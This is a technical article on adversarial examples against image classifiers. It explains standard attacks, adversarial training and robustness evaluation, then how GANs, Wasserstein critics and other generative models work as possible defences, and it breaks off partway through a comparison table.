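# Generative Image Models and the Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers

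## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately changed to make the classifier mislabel it, although a person would still give it the original label. The change can be too small to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since published extensively on attacks and defences.

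Generative image models are networks that learn what images look like, usually well enough to produce new ones. The best-known kinds are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. Researchers have used them to clean attacked images before classification, to classify images, to supply extra training images, and to build attacks. Judging any of these uses requires an agreed way to attack a classifier and count its failures.

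### Classifiers and the definition of an adversarial example

A colour image reaches the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers. MNIST (handwritten digits) is easier, and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) is harder.

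From $x$ the network computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the classifier answers with the most probable class. For an image whose correct label is $y$, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The loss is near zero when the network gives the right class nearly all the probability, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes $x$ to raise it, with the same tool, since the algorithm that computes gradients with respect to the parameters also computes them with respect to the pixels.

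*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial examples using two classifiers, a machine $f_1$ and a human annotator $f_2$. An image $x^*$ is an adversarial version of $x$ if $f_1(x^*) \neq f_1(x)$ while $f_2(x^*) = f_2(x)$. Because a search algorithm cannot practically query a human thousands of times, nearly all experiments replace the annotator with a limit on the distance between $x^*$ and $x$, small enough that the true label should not change.

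### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, requires them to define a precise threat model before claiming robustness and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

Two distances dominate the literature. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean length:

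$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The standard CIFAR-10 budget is $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255$. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same budget as 0.031 and others as $\varepsilon = 8$.

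The usual $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 levels to every one of an image's 3,072 values, or a change of 127 levels to a single value. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 levels of the $\ell_\infty$ budget has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget, so robustness figures for the two distances are not comparable.

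These limits only roughly approximate human judgement. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance measures perceptual similarity perfectly. A large enough budget also makes the test meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker with a budget above 0.5, on the scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into uniform grey.

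A white-box attacker has full access to the classifier, including its architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access. The main options are then to query the classifier and observe its outputs, or to attack a substitute network and try the resulting adversarial examples on the classifier. These examples often transfer because separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes.

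An attacker with white-box access knows every parameter of a defended classifier, but can still fail by running a standard algorithm that the defence happens to disrupt. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the specific defence it targets. For a defence that makes random choices, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume the attacker knows the distribution of those choices but not the draws made at test time.

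### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as if it were a linear function of the pixels near $x$. For a linear function, the worst perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget moves every value by the full amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

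$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack requires one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that it succeeds because small changes to many inputs add up. For a linear score $w^\top x$ over $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. No input moves by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total effect grows with $n$, and images have thousands of inputs. In their best-known demonstration, a shift of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed GoogLeNet's classification of an ImageNet photograph.

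Real networks are only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version usually fall in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's function bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This counts against at least the plain form of the linear explanation, and helps explain why a single step tends to miss the worst point within the perturbation budget.

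Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ maps the result back to the nearest permitted image. For $\ell_\infty$, $\Pi$ simply clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget. They repeated the search from 100,000 such points around each of a few images and found many distinct local maxima with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

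The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss; Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack fixes a wrong answer $t$ and looks for the smallest change that produces it. In the notation of *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018), the attacker minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

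The second term falls until the logit of class $t$ exceeds every other logit by a margin $\kappa$, then stays constant, so a larger $\kappa$ yields more confident errors. Writing $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and searching over $w$ keeps every value of $x'$ between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and implementations such as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) find it by binary search.

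Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, a method that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. The defense had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked versions of its training images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

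$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model permits. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever that attack produced. In practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, substitutes the attacked images for the originals, and updates $\theta$ once. Seven steps of PGD therefore add seven gradient computations to each update, which is the method's main running cost.

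The quality of the inner attack matters. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM images, and on MNIST their network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets a network can overfit to the narrow set of images that FGSM generates and show no resistance to PGD at all. Training against PGD itself held up much better. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with $\varepsilon = 8$, gave these results:

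| Attack | Network supplying the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained only on unmodified images | 86.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images, which reaches 95.2% when the same architecture is trained ordinarily. Athalye and colleagues also note that training only on $\ell_\infty$ adversarial examples gives limited robustness under other distance metrics.

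### Robust accuracy and its upper bounds

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation the threat model permits. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard for these distance budgets even with a single-layer network. Researchers therefore run attacks and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. In experimental results, "robust accuracy" nearly always means this number.

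Testing a classifier with attacks can overestimate its robustness but not underestimate it. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may simply have missed an adversarial example that exists. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In the table above, this bound falls from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD for the same network. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

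Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no permitted perturbation changes the classifier's answer. These bounds are often loose, but they are sometimes close to the upper bounds that attacks provide. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

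For most defences no useful lower bound exists, and then everything depends on the attack. Croce and Hein traced many inflated claims to badly tuned PGD. One culprit is the fixed step size. Another is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident, and a designer can make a network arbitrarily confident by multiplying its logits by a constant without altering a single decision. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with all settings fixed in advance:

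- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Using several attacks matters because their results can differ widely. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy version of the attack left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the logit-ratio version left none. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The Mądry model lost only 3 points, from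 a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, which is partly why adversarial training became the standard for comparing other defences.

Croce and Hein designed the default suite for deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same image. They had to modify it for randomised classifiers. They averaged 20 gradient computations at each step, evaluated each of Square Attack's moves over 20 runs, and dropped FAB because it returns images at the boundary between two classes, where a slight random change in the classifier's output undoes the attack. A robustness figure from running the default suite on a randomised defence is therefore suspect.

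RobustBench, a public leaderboard, builds on AutoAttack and fixes the budgets at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet. It also excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues judge that these features often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. Attackers can replace a step that has no useful gradient with a differentiable approximation (BPDA) or average over random draws (EOT), but these methods must be tailored to each defence and are hard to standardise. The rules exclude many defences that use generative models, because some search for a similar image that the generator can produce, which takes an optimisation loop, and others add random noise to the input before cleaning it, which makes the result random.

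AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy even for models that the leaderboard admits. One defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50% and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced to 7.40%. The AutoAttack result was suspect because Square Attack, a black-box search, had beaten attacks with full access to the gradients. AutoAttack now flags cases where this happens by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained.

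### The conjecture behind generative defences

Almost every arrangement of 3,072 numbers looks like static when displayed as an image. Natural images occupy a tiny part of that space, and researchers commonly assume that they lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. A classifier is trained only on images near this surface, so training does not directly specify how it should behave elsewhere.

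Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples mainly to the linear behavior of classifiers, but they also made an early comparison between classifiers and a "Potemkin village", convincing on naturally occurring data but exposed as a fake at points with low probability under the data distribution. This idea led to the conjecture that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images. On this view, the attacker's perturbation moves an image off the manifold, by a distance too small for a person to notice, to a place where the classifier's answers mean little.

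If attacked pictures are improbable as natural images, a defender needs a good model of natural images. Such a model could flag an attacked picture as improbable, or replace it with a nearby probable one and pass that to the classifier. The classifier would need no retraining and would keep its clean accuracy as long as the model left ordinary pictures unchanged. The defender also would not have to choose a distance measure and a perturbation budget in advance, as adversarial training requires.

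## How GANs and other generative image models work

A GAN is fairly good at producing probable pictures. Its discriminator, the network that tells real pictures from artificial ones, is poor at detecting attacked images, although its role would seem to suit it to flagging improbable pictures.

### The two networks and their loss

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The first network, the generator $G$, takes a latent code $z$ and outputs a picture $G(z)$. The code is a list of $k$ numbers drawn at random from a simple fixed distribution, usually the standard normal. (In the previous section $z$ stood for a classifier's logits; from here on it means a latent code.) All the randomness is in the code, so the same $z$ always gives the same picture. Passing random codes through $G$ produces a distribution of pictures, $p_g$, which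 should match the distribution of real ones, $p_{\text{data}}$. We can draw pictures from $p_g$, but there is no formula for $p_g(x)$, so we can't look up how probable a given picture is.

The second network, the discriminator $D$, takes a picture and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture came from the training set rather than from the generator. It is an ordinary two-class classifier. One formula covers both networks:

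$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is highest when $D$ gives real pictures a score near 1, the second when it gives generated pictures a score near 0. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures and a batch of codes, run the codes through $G$, and change the parameters of $D$ to raise $V$ while $G$ stays fixed.
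2. Draw new codes and change the parameters of $G$ to lower $V$ while $D$ stays fixed.

In the second update, the gradient passes back through the discriminator to the pixels of the generated image, and from there to the generator's parameters. The attacks described earlier use the same kind of pixel gradient to change an image, whereas GAN training uses it to change the generator. Despite the word "adversarial" in the name, GAN training doesn't use adversarial examples and is unrelated to the adversarial training described in the previous section.

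Minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ gives the generator little gradient early in training, when its pictures are so bad that $D(G(z))$ is close to 0. If $D$ is the sigmoid of a score $s$, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$, which has size 0.001 at $D = 0.001$. The slope of $\log D$ there is $1 - D = 0.999$. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same equilibrium and gives a much stronger gradient at the start.

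### The optimal discriminator

Suppose the generator is fixed and the discriminator can be any function at all. Written as an integral over pictures, the loss is

$$V = \int \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_g(x) \log(1 - D(x)) \,\big]\, dx,$$

and the best value of $D(x)$ can be found for each picture separately. With $a = p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b = p_g(x)$ and $y = D(x)$, the task is to maximise $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$. Its derivative, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$, which gives

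$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

If the density of real pictures at some image is 0.8 and the generator's density there is 0.2, the optimal discriminator outputs $D^* = 0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$. This means that in an even mixture of real and generated pictures, four out of five like this one are real. If the generator improves until its density there is also 0.8, $D^*$ falls to 0.5. If its density overshoots to 3.2, $D^*$ falls to 0.2.

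When the two distributions are equal, $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere and the loss is $\log\tfrac12 + \log\tfrac12 = -\log 4$, about $-1.39$. This is the lowest loss the generator can reach against $D^*$, because substituting $D^*$ into the loss gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g)$. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal.

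The argument assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, conditions that training does not meet in practice. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator. Its accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even after the 25 passes, when the generated pictures looked very good. Their explanation is that real and generated pictures each lie on thin surfaces that barely overlap, so a perfect separator exists however close together the surfaces are. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then stays at its maximum of $\log 2$, and the perfect discriminator gives a constant output around every picture, which leaves the generator with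 no gradient to follow. Ordinary GAN training makes progress only because the discriminator has not yet reached this optimum.

### Why the discriminator is not a detector of attacks

The formula for $D^*$ gives reasons to doubt that a low score from a trained discriminator means a picture is unnatural. The score depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so densities of 0.0008 and 0.0002 also give 0.8, although the picture is a thousand times less probable than in the earlier example. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) writes the optimal discriminator as the sigmoid of $\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_g(x)$. As the generator approaches the data distribution, that difference goes to zero for common and rare pictures alike, so with a perfect generator the discriminator's score would contain no information.

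Some images have zero density under both the data distribution and the generator's distribution. For these images, the formula for the optimal discriminator gives $0/0$, so training does not constrain the value of $D$. If adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images, as conjectured, many of them are in this region.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a GAN's discriminator can detect adversarial attacks. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) used an unmodified discriminator to score attacked pictures from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Under all five attacks they tried, including FGSM and PGD, attacked pictures tended to score lower than clean ones, and the more damaging attacks produced the lowest scores. This is evidence that the discriminator responds to some effect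 of the attacks. But the attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew the discriminator was being used for detection could add its score to the loss and raise it with the same gradient steps. In their toy example, a GAN trained on two clusters of points, the discriminator gave high scores to some regions with no data. Some clean CIFAR-10 pictures also scored low. One threshold they suggest, the average score of attacked pictures, would miss every attacked picture that scores above that average.

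Results are less encouraging in anomaly detection, where the unusual inputs are ordinary pictures of an unfamiliar class. In *Fence GAN*, Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019) note that earlier researchers had found the discriminator's score ineffective for this purpose. They attribute this to the GAN loss, which pushes generated pictures into the same region as the real ones. They changed the loss so that the generator places its pictures around the edge of the data. The resulting discriminator beat the other detectors they compared on all but one class in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. So a discriminator can learn a boundary around the data if it trains against pictures just outside that boundary, which a standard GAN is not designed to produce.

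A discriminator may fail to detect altered images even when it is trained alongside the attack. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) describes a GAN built to alter photographs of faces, whose discriminator gave every picture a score of about 0.5, whether or not it had been altered. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a detector, describes existing discriminator-based detectors as generally designed for specific attack scenarios.

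### The Wasserstein loss

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same value for two separate distributions whether they are far apart or nearly touching. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced it with the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth-mover distance. If one distribution is a pile of earth and the other is the shape the pile should have, the distance is the least total work needed to reshape it, counting mass times distance moved:

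$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x - y\|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans that pair mass from the first distribution with mass from the second. Their example is two parallel line segments a distance $\theta$ apart, with the data spread along one and the generator's output along the other. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ other than zero. Moving the generator from $\theta = 1$ to $\theta = 0.1$ therefore cuts the Wasserstein distance by nine tenths and leaves the divergence unchanged.

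Nobody can search all transport plans between distributions of images, but a theorem known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives another way to compute the distance:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \leq 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[f(G(z))].$$

The condition $\|f\|_L \leq 1$ means that $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, so its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs, $|f(x) - f(x')| \leq \|x - x'\|_2$. A network called the critic serves as $f$ and replaces the discriminator, outputting an unbounded score instead of a probability. The critic is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and the generator is trained to narrow it.

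Without the Lipschitz condition, the critic could increase the gap without limit by scaling up its outputs. The condition makes the gap reflect the distance between the real and generated data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which all the real data sit at 0 and all the generated data at some $t > 0$. The critic $f(x) = -x$ is optimal there, and the gap it produces is exactly $t$. The difficulty is making a neural network satisfy the condition, and there are three common methods for doing so.

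**Weight clipping.** After each update, Arjovsky and colleagues reset any critic weight outside $[-0.01, 0.01]$ to the nearer endpoint. This limits the critic's slope only indirectly, to some constant that depends on the architecture. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the condition, but kept it because it was simple and worked reasonably well. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that critics clipped during training on toy data learned functions that were far too simple, and that their weights clustered at the two ends of the permitted interval. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping thresholds they tried.

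**Gradient penalty.** Gulrajani and colleagues instead added a term to the loss that the critic minimises:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\|_2 - 1)^2\big], \qquad \hat x = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\,G(z),$$

with $\lambda = 10$ and $\epsilon$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Here $D$ is the critic. The penalty controls the slope directly, but only at points on straight lines between real and generated pictures, and only as a soft preference. They chose those lines because the optimal critic has slope 1 along lines joining matched real and generated points, though the pairs they sample are random. To test it they trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Counting an Inception score above 5 as success (the Inception score is a common measure of quality and variety), the penalised version alone succeeded on 147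 architectures, both versions on 42, neither on 11, and the standard GAN loss alone on none. The Lipschitz condition itself only asks for a slope of at most 1, and Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, argue for a weaker penalty than one that forces the slope to equal 1.

**Spectral normalisation.** Miyato and colleagues rescale the weights so that no layer can stretch its input. The most a matrix $W$ can lengthen any vector is its largest singular value, $\sigma(W)$, so they use $W/\sigma(W)$ in place of $W$. Common activation functions such as ReLU do not stretch anything either, and the Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers:

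$$\|f\|_L \leq \prod_{l} \sigma(W^l).$$

After normalisation every factor is 1, and so is the bound. Computing $\sigma(W)$ exactly at each step would be slow, but a cheap iterative estimate is good enough. The method controls the slope everywhere, including places where there are neither real nor generated pictures. A gradient penalty cannot do that, and its effect also shifts as the generator's output moves during training. (For convolutional layers Miyato and colleagues flatten the weights into a matrix, which gives the right value only up to a constant factor.)

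The bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 4. Normalising both layers produces a network that shrinks every input to a quarter of its length, which is much flatter than the constraint requires. *Discriminator optimal transport* (2019) reports that the layer-by-layer estimate seems too high in many cases.

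### A smooth critic and a separate classifier

These methods make the critic robust by limiting how much its output can change when its input changes a little. If a critic is 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, cannot change its score by more than 0.5. *Rob-GAN* (2018) also connects a small Lipschitz constant to resistance to adversarial perturbations.

The classifier that a defender wants to protect is a separate network, and the GAN loss doesn't include its weights. Smoothing the critic helps GAN training and may give the defender a better generator, but it doesn't change the classifier's gradients or limit how far a perturbation can move its logits. The exception is a design in which the discriminator is also the classifier, which a later section covers.

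### Mode collapse and the generator's range

A generator can produce convincing images and still model the data badly. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes one such failure, mode collapse, as generating "very similar samples for different inputs". It happens because the generator and discriminator are updated in turn. While the discriminator is fixed, the generator can minimize its loss by mapping every input to the image that scores highest, since the loss doesn't reward variety.

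Suppose the real data are spread evenly over the ten digits and the generator draws only ones, with the same variety as the real ones. For a typical image of a one, the generator's density $p_g$ is ten times the data density $p_{\text{data}}$, so the optimal discriminator outputs $1/11$, or about 0.09. For the other nine digits it outputs 1. This penalises the collapse, but the generator can lower its loss by switching entirely to sevens, after which the discriminator adjusts and the cycle repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training $G$ too much without updating $D$ for this reason.

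Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a Wasserstein critic prevents mode collapse because one can train it to its optimum before each generator update, so the generator cannot exploit a fixed critic. This argument assumes an optimal critic, but a real critic is a finite network with an approximate Lipschitz constraint. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that Lipschitz control does not remove mode collapse.

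A defence that relies on a generator can misclassify clean images that the generator never learned to produce. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), replaces each input with the closest image $G(z)$ it can find, then classifies that image. If the generator never learned to draw sevens with a crossbar, a clean image of a crossed seven is replaced with something else.

Even without mode collapse, a generator with a short latent code cannot reproduce every image. Miyato and colleagues used codes of 128 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. The outputs of a linear generator, $G(z) = Az + b$, would then lie in a flat surface of at most 128 dimensions, and a step in any of the at least 2,944 perpendicular directions would leave that surface. A generator built from ReLU units is linear within each of many regions of the latent space, so its range, the set of all pictures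 it can produce, is made up of such flat pieces. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, for the usual activation functions, the range lies in a countable union of surfaces of dimension at most $k$, the length of the code. When $k$ is smaller than the number of pixel values, the range has zero volume in the space of images, so a picture with random pixel values has probability zero of lying exactly on it. Natural photographs may lie on a low-dimensional surface of their own, but two such surfaces almost never coincide over an extended region, so even a good generator can usually produce only a close copy of a photograph.

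A generator's range also contains unnatural pictures, so being in the range is weaker evidence that a picture is natural than it might seem. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) reports that a search over latent codes sometimes produced noise-like pictures, which did not happen when codes were drawn at random in the usual way. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019) constructs codes that are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones but make a trained generator output pictures unlike its training data. How well this works depends on the length of the code and the variety of the training set, and some GANs with residual networks resisted it even when trained on CIFAR-10.

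### Four other kinds of generative model

**Variational autoencoders.** A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has a generator, called the decoder, and pairs it with an encoder that maps a picture to a distribution over latent codes, $q(z|x)$. The decoder defines a probability $p(x|z)$, typically a normal distribution centred on the picture it draws. The probability of a picture averages this over all codes, which is too expensive to compute, so training maximises a lower bound:

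$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term of the VAE objective rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal, and it keeps the codes close to the simple distribution that new codes are drawn from. Arjovsky and Bottou explain that training by likelihood heavily penalizes a model for leaving out real pictures but penalizes it very little for generating unreal ones, so it tends to produce the opposite error to mode collapse. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, list blurry output as a persistent complaint about VAEs. The likelihood also depends on noise that the model adds to each pixel. Arjovsky and colleagues cite a best-fitting noise level of around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the standard $\ell_\infty$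 attack budget, and note that papers omit this noise when they display samples.

**Autoregressive models.** An autoregressive model treats a picture as a sequence of values and predicts each from those before it. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole picture, and training minimises its negative logarithm:

$$-\log p(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

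PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, using a convolutional network whose filters are masked so that no prediction can use later pixels. Unlike a GAN or a VAE, it gives an exact $p(x)$, but it has to generate a picture one pixel at a time. Bauer and Bindschaedler point out that likelihood often doesn't match human judgement, that the background colour alone can change it a lot, and that pictures with lower likelihood can look clearer and more realistic. These problems make an exact probability less useful to a defender who flags improbable pictures.

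**Energy-based models.** An energy-based model is a network that assigns each picture a single number, the energy $E_\theta(x)$, with low energy meaning high probability:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{-E_\theta(x)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \int e^{-E_\theta(x)}\,dx.$$

The normalising constant $Z_\theta$, or partition function, sums over every possible picture. Goodfellow and colleagues describe it and its gradient as intractable for all but trivial cases. Training again minimises $-\log p_\theta(x) = E_\theta(x) + \log Z_\theta$. The gradient of this objective is the energy gradient at real pictures minus the average energy gradient at pictures drawn from the model, so each step lowers the energy of real pictures and raises the energy of generated ones. Drawing pictures from the model requires a long random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo), which is slow and can get stuck in one part of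 the space. Comparing the probabilities of two pictures is easy, however, because $Z_\theta$ cancels: $\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_\theta(x') = E_\theta(x') - E_\theta(x)$.

**Diffusion models.** A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of noise. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models*, describe the standard version as two chains of steps. The forward process has nothing to learn. It starts from a picture $x_0$ and at each of $T$ steps shrinks it slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, with variance $\beta_t$. The steps combine into one formula,

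$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s),$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$ the picture keeps about 95% of its contrast under noise of standard deviation 0.32. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ it keeps 10%, and almost everything is noise. The reverse process starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, drawing each $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution whose mean comes from a trained network. Its training maximises a lower bound on $\log p(x_0)$, which in practice reduces to a simple task, predicting the noise that someone has just added:

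$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ weights the noise levels. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The network is therefore a denoiser for every noise level it trained on. Multiplying the same prediction by $-1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, which points towards more probable images. Diffusion purification applies the denoiser to inputs that may be adversarial.

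A defender or an attacker can take different things from each kind of model:

| Model | Samples | Range to project onto | Likelihood | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | One pass through the generator | Yes, at most $k$-dimensional; finding the code takes a search | None | No |
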